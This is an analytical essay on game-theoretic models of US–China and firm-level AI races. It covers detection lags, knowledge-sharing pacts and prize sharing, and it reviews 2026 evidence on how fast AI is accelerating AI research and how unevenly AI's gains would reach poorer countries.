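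In an AI race, a cheater can keep its head start. Fudenberg and Koh study this in their model of two AI firms that either race or keep pace with safety research. Two cutoffs for the disaster rate determine what the firms do. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If the yearly disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the two cutoffs are

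(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and g is one half. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 percent. If the yearly disaster rate is below 5 percent, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Above 10 percent, racing forever is no longer stable, because the firm in front would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

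Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress. AI companies often have stronger models internally than they have released. In this version, a model becomes visible, and can earn profits or create danger, only when the firm deploys it after a lag of L years. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival can react. The rival then races too but never closes the gap, because both are now moving at top speed.

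The longer it takes to detect cheating, the more a firm gains by it. In the example, when the disaster rate is 6 percent, firms that discount profits at 25 percent a year can keep pacing only if the detection lag is no longer than about 13 months. At a disaster rate of 7 percent they can tolerate a lag of about 29 months, and at 10 percent or more they can tolerate any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the firms could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release.

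The faster the takeoff, the larger the lead a cheater can gain before being detected. If safety research moves at half of top speed, a six-month lag in detection allows a lead worth three months of progress at top speed. Assuming a steady pace, that is 2.5 percent of a ten-year takeoff, 12.5 percent of a two-year takeoff and 50 percent of a six-month takeoff. Companies may test and release models faster when progress is faster, but government inspections and negotiations would be harder to speed up.

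A faster takeoff also raises the cutoffs. If AI in the example moved twice as fast while safety research did not speed up, α and β would double and g would fall to one quarter. The cutoffs would rise from 5 and 10 percent to 15 and 30 percent. At a disaster rate of 7 percent, firms that could pace themselves before would now race. They might expect faster progress to be more dangerous, which would make restraint easier. If the disaster rate tripled to 21 percent, they could again tolerate a lag of about 27 months. In this model, a faster takeoff therefore makes restraint harder unless the danger rises more than the speed does.

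Rivals also need to see when the other stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that cannot restart development once they stop. When one firm stops, a rival that has not yet noticed moves further ahead and prolongs the danger. If firms are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if it had known the other would follow. A faster takeoff would presumably have a similar effect to slower detection, because the rival would get further ahead in each week of delay.

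In that model, somewhat faster monitoring can make cooperation harder when firms only partly trust each other to be rational, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Once monitoring is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

### The costs of a long takeoff

A slow takeoff gives countries more time to catch cheating, but also more time to cheat, including a longer early period when the large gains are still far away.

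The agreement may also weaken over time. When Gan doubles both the length of takeoff and the planned pause, from 36 to 72 months, the agreement still cannot hold past month 19.1. That is about half of the shorter pause but only about a quarter of the longer one. Inspectors have a longer takeoff to monitor, but the computing power available to a cheater grows just as fast as before.

Checking compliance may become harder too. Scher and Thiergart warn that better algorithms reduce the computing power a secret project needs, and that new training methods could let many small data centres work as one. Inspectors might then have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After five years it would need about 3,100, few enough to fit in a single 5,000-chip site. Inspection technology would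 also improve over those years, and it is hard to say whether inspectors or cheaters would gain more. If takeoff is slow because better algorithms are hard to find, the difficulty of inspection would also grow more slowly.

An agreement that slows takeoff can lead to a faster one later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that chips keep accumulating during a ban on large training runs, so AI may improve very suddenly when the ban ends. The same growth in computing power shortens the response window in Gan's model. The essay also predicts that a slow takeoff would involve more developers and spread powerful models more widely. An agreement between the United States and China would then have to include other countries, or accept that some of them would catch up without being bound by any agreement.

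Agreements can also collapse for political reasons. A two-year takeoff might fall within one American presidential term, while a twenty-year takeoff would span at least five elections. The last column gives the chance that an agreement survives both politics and one attempt to cheat at the start. It assumes that the agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year for political reasons, that a secret project needs the whole takeoff to succeed, and that inspectors need six months on average to find one.

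| Length of takeoff | Inspectors find the project in time | No political collapse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 99% | 39% |
| 1 year | 86% | 95% | 82% |
| 2 years | 98% | 90% | 89% |
| 5 years | over 99% | 77% | 77% |
| 20 years | over 99% | 36% | 36% |

Nearly all the benefit of extra time comes in the first two years. In a longer takeoff, inspectors would almost certainly find the project, and further time mostly raises the chance that the agreement collapses for political reasons. If inspectors needed two years on average to find a project, the best takeoff length would be about five years. The table somewhat understates the benefit of slow takeoffs, because countries whose agreement collapsed in the third year of a twenty-year takeoff would have time to negotiate another.

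## How the size and durability of the lead change the answer

Takeoff speed affects a sharing agreement mainly through the gap between leader and follower. If both countries speed up together, the follower is still worth keeping as a partner when the large gains arrive, as the timing argument requires. If only the leader speeds up, the follower may soon have nothing to offer or threaten with, as in the models of shifting power. The effect therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap when takeoff begins and on whether it then closes or grows.

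### Knowledge in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager built their model of a technology race around this gap. Two states accumulate basic AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. Each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery and a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states. After the results are known, the leader can give the other state as many of its extra discoveries as it likes.

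Both states earn a steady income from what they know. They split the income from knowledge they have in common, while the leader keeps all the income from a discovery that only it has. At some unknown point, one more discovery turns out to be transformative AI. In every later period, the state that made it collects a prize and the other suffers a loss, and neither has any further moves.

Without an agreement, the two states usually race. Under the agreement, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one of its older ones with the follower, so the follower stays the same number of discoveries behind. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the follower does any research, sharing ends for good and the race begins.

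Under the pact, the follower agrees to lose the race. In return, it gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for the research, and because the leader has already tested what it shares, the follower doesn't repeat the leader's accidents. The leader is assured of coming first. It also gives up less by sharing than it might seem, because a follower that kept racing would on average have made discoveries of its own just as quickly.

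This sharing is fairly limited because the leader keeps the final discovery for itself. The follower gets a share of everything that comes before transformative AI, but no share of transformative AI itself. The model better explains how two states could avoid a race than how they could divide the largest gains.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery each period, and each advance at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the pact holds only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. A follower one discovery behind prefers to race because its chance of overtaking is too good, and a leader three or more ahead prefers to stop sharing.

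A discovery is worth 0.9 a period to the leader if it keeps the discovery to itself and 0.45 if both states have it. Withholding one discovery gains the leader 0.45 a period forever, or about 9 in total, but leads to a race, with more accidents and some chance of losing the prize. That chance shrinks as the follower falls further behind, and with a large enough lead the gain of 9 outweighs the expected losses from the race.

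The leader is willing to share only when the stakes are high. If losing the race leaves a country only 1 worse off per period, instead of 4, the follower would accept the pact however far behind it is, but the leader would never offer it. Raising the stakes makes the leader willing to share with a follower that is further behind, but makes a close follower less willing to give up. The pact then works only if the follower is neither too close nor too far behind.

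The outcome also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind drops out, so the states avoid a race but the leader has no reason to share. If they are worth a great deal, both states are so tempted to break the pact that it can't hold, whatever the gap between them.

### What a takeoff does to a moderate gap

A fast takeoff can make the gap between two states too large for a workable agreement, even if the lead in months stays the same. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the frontier advances by one discovery every three months, so the gap is two discoveries. The states are still negotiating when takeoff begins and the leader's pace triples to one discovery a month. The follower's pace triples only when it reaches the same point six months later, and by then the gap has grown to six discoveries.

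| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader's new discoveries | Follower's new discoveries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

The gap reaches three discoveries after about six weeks, and from then on the leader would refuse to share. If the pace of discovery instead grew steadily and took ten years to triple, a six-month lead would not amount to three discoveries for nearly four years. That would give diplomats much more time to negotiate while the leader was still willing to share.

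A pact signed before takeoff would avoid the problem, because the leader hands over one discovery for each new one it makes, which keeps the gap at two discoveries at any pace. A faster pace can also help when rivals start out too close. A follower three months behind might trail by only one discovery, which is too small a gap for a deal, but if takeoff doubles the pace of both countries, a three-month lag equals a gap of two.

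The example fixes the workable gap at two, but in a real takeoff the gap would probably change. In the model, frequent discoveries make a pact easier to sustain. But the pact also requires that each discovery is unlikely to be the last and that ordinary advances are not too lucrative. Both conditions look harder to meet as takeoff nears its end.

### Why payments can fail where knowledge holds

The leader could instead pay the follower to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager find cases where only payments work, and others where payments fail but sharing knowledge succeeds. A follower that takes money and does no research falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes, so its threat to resume racing gets weaker.

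Suppose a follower ten discoveries behind would give up the race even without being paid. The leader would stop paying at ten, so the follower would start racing at nine, while it still had some chance. Foreseeing that, the leader would stop paying at eight, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the gap constant, so the follower can still threaten to race. Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the next one may be a long way off. Sharing knowledge works better than paying when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still distant, which describes the early part of a takeoff better than the end.

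The pact can hold without perfect inspection by either side. In one extension of the model, the follower can do research in secret, and the pact still survives for some parameter values, such as when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely enough to make secret research risky. In another, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over discoveries one at a time on a fixed timetable. This second pact can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has made no progress may have nothing left to hand over.

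Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, and many countries without such weapons objected. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within a decade. The final text of 1968 included a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. On this reading, the two powers offered help because the objectors were close enough to building a bomb to matter, and the objectors accepted because they were still far enough behind.

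The evidence that civilian nuclear assistance itself restrained anyone is mixed. About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but some studies find that countries receiving assistance are more likely to pursue weapons. Dane Swango (2014) denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade. The precedent also involves two superpowers bargaining with much weaker states. The Soviet Union never accepted civilian reactors as a reason to give up its own bombs, and China may see itself as more like the Soviet Union than like the countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons.

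### When a lead feeds on itself

In Stafford and Trager's race model, both states make discoveries at the same average rate, so the gap between them changes only by luck. A real lead might shrink as rivals copy the leader, or grow as early gains fund further progress. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models both possibilities for two economic blocs.

The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, deployment and hardware. Imitation and catch-up investment tend to close each gap. But the gaps also widen one another, because the leader learns how to improve its AI by using it at scale, better AI spreads further, and higher income pays for more chips and data centres.

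When hardware is plentiful, the result depends on four numbers. Let a and b be the yearly rates at which the quality and deployment gaps would close by themselves. Let β be how strongly wider deployment improves quality, and ρ how strongly better quality widens deployment. If a and b are both positive, the lead fades when

a × b > β × ρ.

Suppose a and b are both 0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, a leader that is twice as far along in both quality and deployment will be about 1.4 times as far along seven years later. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the same leader will be four times as far along after seven years and sixteen times after fourteen. If the quality gap widens by itself because the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, the lead doesn't fade, whatever the other numbers are.

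A shortage of hardware slows the leader down but may also protect its lead. Let c be the rate at which the hardware gap closes, and μ how strongly extra income increases hardware. The lead fades only if a × (c − μ) > β × μ. If a and c are both 0.2 and μ is 0.05, the lead fades as long as β is below 0.6. If the leader reinvests more of its income, the same shortage can keep its rival from catching up, because the rival can't afford enough hardware.

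Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The results below are for economies in which investment responds quickly.

| Leader's head start | Lead fades | Lead lasts, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

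A longer head start makes an extreme outcome more likely but has almost no effect on whether the lead fades, which depends on the feedback between the gaps. The lasting leads in the middle column were mild, and the leader's income was on average about 30 percent higher after 20 years.

Much of the pessimism in these shares comes from the ranges Sytsma chose, and the shares are not forecasts. Sytsma let the quality gap change by anywhere from a 30 percent decrease to a 50 percent increase a year, with every value equally likely. The leader's technological advantage was therefore assumed to compound in about five-eighths of the runs, and those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 remaining runs, more than half ended with the lead fading and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and works as intended,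 and it leaves out alliances and most political responses.

Sytsma estimates how fast a self-feeding gap could grow, and the estimate depends partly on takeoff speed. Software progress in AI currently runs at about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. Suppose automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast, which adds three times the current rate. Suppose also that half of that progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy, and that the follower can't copy a quarter of the speed-up. The gap then grows by 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53 a year. If the follower can copy all but a twentieth of the speed-up, the gap grows by about 0.1 a year, and if it can copy everything, the speed-up adds nothing to the gap. A very fast takeoff may therefore entrench a leader less than a slower one if the follower can copy much more of the speed-up.

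An agreement to share knowledge could therefore decide whether a lead lasts. In the example where β and ρ are 0.3, the lead grows because 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04, which is less than 0.09. If sharing raised the rate at which the quality gap closes from 0.2 to 0.5, the product would be 0.10 and the lead would fade. If the same agreement were signed after the leader's AI had begun to improve itself, knowledge would have to spread much faster to have that effect.

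A follower's ability to retaliate also depends on what drives the lead. Sytsma tested what happens when a follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where the leader's technology was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 percent of cases where it was. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent figure to about 25 percent. A self-enforcing agreement relies on the threat of retaliation, which could stop being effective quite early in a fast takeoff.

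### Rivals who are nearly level

Goldstein and Salib argue that near equality is ideal for reaching an agreement. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead might as well run, but two runners who start level should agree to call it off. Likewise, a country that could easily lose the AI race has more to gain by cooperating than one that is almost sure to win. The insurance argument leads to the same conclusion, since the surplus from a deal is largest when the odds are even.

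They add that small leads are worth little if the gain grows with the square of the lead, as in their example of AI that is 5 or 10 percent better than a rival's. The first percentage point is then worth only 0.2 percent of world output, and the eleventh is worth 4.2 percent. A country that is level with its rival therefore gains little from its first investments in racing, and the rival can cancel them by investing as much. This is less reassuring if the rival can't see the investment, because each cheap early step leads to a more valuable one.

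In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, firms that are level can slow down together, but a leader has to slow down first and let its rival catch up. In one example, a leader that lets its rival catch up and then ends up racing anyway earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. The leader gives up its lead only if it expects the rival to hold back afterwards. If safety research is far enough behind, the leader races whatever it expects the rival to do.

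*Agreements Have a Clock* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about a pause. In its main example, the pause can last until month 18.9 because the follower relies mostly on copying and slows down as it catches up. If copying provides 41 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 percent, the pause can last only until month 2.5, and with no copying the pause cannot start. When the two sides are exactly equal, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so monitoring helps only if a cheater needs a long lead to win (at least about seven months in the example).

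Goldstein and Salib ask how much rivals would gain from a deal, while Gan asks whether either rival could catch the other breaking it in time to respond. Near equals seem to have the most to gain and the least time to respond, so they depend most on good inspection. Halving the cost of monitoring would let a pause begin even with a follower that had as much computing power as the leader. Goldstein and Salib think inspection is feasible because the best models need large, conspicuous facilities. The joint laboratory they propose might also give the partners more time than a pause would, since a cheater would have to get ahead of a project that was still making progress.

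In Gan's model, a pause can also last longer when the leader would get a smaller share of the control over AI in an open race. If the leader would get 60 percent instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the pause can last only until month 2.9. If the leader would get 45 percent, the pause can last until month 25.7. So the easiest partner to hold to a pause is one whose research depends on the leader's and whose stake in the outcome is at least as large as the leader's.

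### Sharing the prize itself

Countries could also leave the gap as it is and reduce what the winner gains over the loser. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) calculates how much of the prize the winner would have to share. Tan takes option models, which economists use to study when competing firms should make an irreversible investment, and applies them to two states deciding when to deploy AGI.

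The first state to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other state receives a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are

deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares them. As long as S is below one half, the state prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than

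I / [π(1 − 2S)],

however terrible D is.

Suppose I is 10, π is 80 percent and D is 100. With no sharing, a state deploys as soon as the prize is worth 12.5, although deployment makes the two states better off in total only if the prize is worth at least 62.5. Sharing 20 percent raises the point of deployment to 20.8, sharing 30 percent raises it to 31.3, and sharing 40 percent raises it to exactly 62.5. With an even split, neither state ever gains by going first. In general, the required share is

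(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

which is always below one half and gets closer to it as the catastrophe gets worse.

A faster takeoff would raise the required share if it left less time for safety research. Tan assumes that research makes AI safer over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If two years of research give an 80 percent chance of safe AI, six months give about 33 percent. Cutting the research time from two years to six months would then raise the required share from 40 to 47 percent.

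The risk of catastrophe cancels out of a state's decision only because the state expects its rival to deploy even if it waits. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where both states can hold back, the danger does deter them. The two states in Tan's model are also identical, so neither leads, but Tan does consider what inspection would reveal about a gap between rivals. A leader that knew its rival was far behind could spend longer on safety, while a follower that learned the leader was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system. Sharing the gains would give that follower less reason to rush.

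Tan suggests sharing through a windfall clause. The reasoning about who gains by going first applies to both companies and states, but a dominant state, unlike a company, can't be taken to court over such a clause. Doubts about payment quickly weaken the incentive. If both states in the example think a promise of 40 percent has only an even chance of being kept, it is worth 20 percent to them, and they deploy once the prize is worth 20.8. To raise that threshold back to 62.5, they would have to promise each other 80 percent.

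## How fast progress is now, and when the gains would reach other countries

The arguments about timing, power and inspection all assume a speed of takeoff and a date for the large gains. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence on both. At least one leading company was improving its AI much faster than before, while the gains still looked years away for most countries. Takeoff begins only when AI reaches roughly human level, so today's pace is indirect evidence of how fast takeoff would be.

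### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and the evaluators would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

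The evaluators relied partly on an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guess that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from using AI in research. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

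Other ways of doing the analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Counting models from all developers gives 1.4. That could mean Anthropic is improving faster than its rivals, but the index may also have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

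Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The evaluators saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but they changed their minds several times and are not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details could show competitors how to go faster, in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

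This secrecy is also a problem for a sharing agreement, because a follower needs to know how fast the leader is moving and the leader has a good commercial reason not to tell it. The company's own public account was not a reliable substitute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Public releases would not have helped much either. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

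In October, however, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The company surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked its models on an index of 92 tests. After April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, but the difference is not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either a modest speed-up or none. A 30 percent speed-up would be within the range that METR considers plausible for Anthropic, so the two companies may differ less than their headline findings suggest.

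In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI that helps people build its successors, whereas many forecasters use the term for AI that builds them by itself. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that he also credited Google's research spending, computers and custom chips. A chief executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but this one is more recent than the lab's October report, and the lab may have sped up since then.

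OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) at the company completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by kind of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

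Open-ended research looks harder still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which a Princeton team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and they stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, an agent that can't tell which ideas deserve more work would probably need people to direct it, which would limit how fast a takeoff could go.

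### Forecasts of what comes next

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on two milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

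Both forecasters had found that AI was learning to do longer coding tasks faster than they expected. They now think the length of task it can handle doubles about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Their forecasts for the expert-level milestone also moved about a year and a half closer. Because both dates moved by a similar amount, the update changes when they expect takeoff to start much more than how long they expect it to last.

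Some people expect the change sooner. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months. Kokotajlo's forecast is also older than METR's findings.

A simple calculation connects these findings to the length of takeoff. Suppose that going from human-level to far superhuman AI would take ten years at the 2024–2025 pace of progress. The ten-year figure is invented, and the speed-up is measured against that pace.

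| Speed-up when takeoff begins | Takeoff lasts, if the speed-up stays constant | Takeoff lasts, if the speed-up doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 7.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 times | 5.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

For takeoff speed, whether the speed-up keeps growing matters more than how large it is now. The evidence on bottlenecks is therefore about the most useful there is, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

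### Why income lags behind ability

A large gain in what AI can do may produce a much smaller gain in output, even inside an AI company. Anthropic staff who used its strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the evaluators gave these informal polls very little weight. Even if the staff were right, the company could be moving only twice as fast. This would happen if AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45 percent unchanged.

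The same thing happens in a whole economy. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses a standard model in which output Y comes from many tasks, each done by a person or a machine:

Y = (K/f)ᶠ × (L/(1 − f))¹⁻ᶠ

Suppose AI increases output tenfold in the tasks that make up a fifth of an economy. Total output then rises by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.2, which is about 1.6. For a larger gain, businesses have to hand over more of the other tasks to machines, and for physical work that means buying robots, vehicles and power supplies. AI could in principle become far superhuman with hardly any increase in the fraction of tasks that machines do.

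Revenue reaches the leading AI companies sooner. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and Kokotajlo put it at around $10 billion annualised, which is less than 0.01 percent of the world's output of about $110 trillion. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion, or nearly 1 percent, though few firms have grown that fast at that size.

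Revenue also overstates what a leading country can share. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. A government that promised other nations a fraction of AI profits might have to wait some years for any profits to share.

Forecasts for the wider economy vary widely. Coefficient Giving says most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. An extra 0.3 points a year would raise output by about 3 percent over a decade. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts expected growth of roughly 5 percent in 2050, and economists expected less. In Coefficient Giving's own scenario, growth reaches 18 percent a year, enough to double output about every four years, but only after machines can do every task.

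### When poorer countries would gain

In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, the richest economies take 15 years to automate fully. Automation starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows as only the hardest tasks remain. Poorer countries go through the same process ten years later. The estimates cover the 5.4 billion people who live in low- and middle-income countries other than China and have an average income of about $4,200 a year.

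The lag has several causes. More of a rich country's output comes from banking, law and software, which AI can automate before farming or mining. Poorer countries pay higher interest on loans for machines, and more often lack reliable electricity and skilled managers. Low wages also reduce the savings from automation. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $65,000 in Seattle, but not if it replaces one who earns $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi.

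A simple formula turns the difference in costs into years:

lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage).

If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in a poorer country, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years, because a tenfold fall takes about 3.3 halvings. Historical figures are similar. The internet reached poor countries roughly six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

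After 25 years, the ten-year lag leaves average incomes in poorer countries at about a fifth of what they would have been with no lag. In a rough calculation, the delayed countries spend ten years growing at their old rate instead of at 18 percent. If the old rate is 2 percent, they lose 16 percentage points of growth a year, which compounds to about a fivefold difference. With a five-year lag, the difference would be only 2.2-fold. The length of takeoff doesn't affect this calculation because every country spends the same number of years automating.

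Takeoff speed could still change the lag. If rapidly improving AI halved the cost of machines every year, the lag in the example would shrink to 3.3 years and the final difference in income to 1.7-fold. If AI got smarter without making robots and power stations cheaper, the lag would stay at ten years. A five-year takeoff would then finish automating the leading economies five years before poorer countries began. Everyone would eventually be richer, but for a long time the poorer countries would depend on others that had already changed completely.

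The assumption of full automation may be too strong. If AI takes over mental work but robots still perform poorly, countries with many young workers could specialise in making physical goods, and Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point would then matter much less. AI might also shorten the lag by supplying expertise that poorer countries lack, such as chemical engineering. But a fixed lag of ten years seems fairly optimistic, given that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

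### Gains to the leader and gains to its partners

In these estimates, Coefficient Giving groups China with the frontier economies because it is already automating its factories quickly. So if the United States shared its AI, China could probably put it to work soon after the United States did, while Malawi might wait a decade.

Model access and technical knowledge are worth little to a partner like Malawi until it has the machines and electricity to use them. Suppose a recipient has a discount factor of 0.9 and its surplus from the agreement will grow tenfold. If the larger gains are five years away, the timing formula implies that the agreement can withstand a temptation worth 62 years of today's surplus. Adding a ten-year adoption lag reduces that to 28 years' worth. Cash transfers would avoid the adoption lag, but the leader would have to earn the money first.

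A leading country that financed power grids and machinery in poorer countries to speed up adoption might create a surplus much larger than its own costs. Coefficient Giving estimates that each year taken off the adoption lag is worth $42.6 trillion in today's money to the poorer countries, more than a third of the world's annual output. But the countries that would gain most from this help have the least to offer in return and the least power to punish a broken promise.

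Whether sharing lasts also depends on what happens after the leading economies have automated. If growth stays high everywhere, the income gap stays at about fivefold and partners still have a lot to lose by leaving an agreement. If AI's boost to growth fades, poorer countries catch up as they go through the same boom later. They may also catch up while growth stays high, if the ideas behind it are easy to copy. In both cases, they gradually need the agreement less.

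### Four combinations of ability and income

Ability and income can move at different speeds, so there are four cases. Researchers do not seem to have modelled the two speeds together, so the table is an inference from models that deal with one at a time.

| | Large returns arrive quickly | Large returns arrive slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's abilities rise fast** | The timing argument for sharing is strongest, if neither country becomes dominant | The power-shift argument against sharing is strongest |
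| **AI's abilities rise slowly** | Time for inspection and large gains both support sharing | The argument that a long wait makes cheating pay is strongest |

Sharing is probably easiest when AI abilities rise slowly but returns come quickly. Companies might, for example, spend ten years putting existing AI to work in every industry while the most advanced models improved gradually. Inspectors would then have years to find a secret project, and every country would have a growing income to lose if it were caught running one.

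If both are fast, the large gains are close enough for even a fairly impatient government to care about them. Much then depends on whether the leader still needs its partner when the gains arrive. The insurance argument also applies, as long as the countries sign an agreement before takeoff begins.

If progress is slow and the gains are slow to reach other countries, inspection works well, but governments have little to protect for a long time. Shallow agreements would suit this case because they give countries less reason to cheat. Countries could deepen them later, as the gains got closer.

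Fast abilities with slow returns is the hardest case, because power shifts before there is much to distribute. Fearon's two-period model of a rising and a declining state shows this if the second period is worth G instead of 1. The declining state then fights if

δG(p₁ − p₂) > 1 − p₁ + c.

As before, let the declining state's chance of winning be 0.7 now (p₁) and 0.5 later (p₂), the cost of fighting (c) be 0.2 and δ be 0.9. If G is 1, peace holds. If G is 10, because most of the gains arrive after the shift in power, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 0.5, so the declining state fights. It would still fight if the cost of war grew in proportion to the total gains, which would raise the right side to about 1.35. But if the gains come early, so that there is already 10 to divide in the first period, the right side becomes 3.2 and peace holds.

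For a country that is behind in an AI race, fighting could just mean keeping its own AI project. A deal would require it to give up that project now, but most of its promised share of the gains would come later, when it could no longer enforce the deal.

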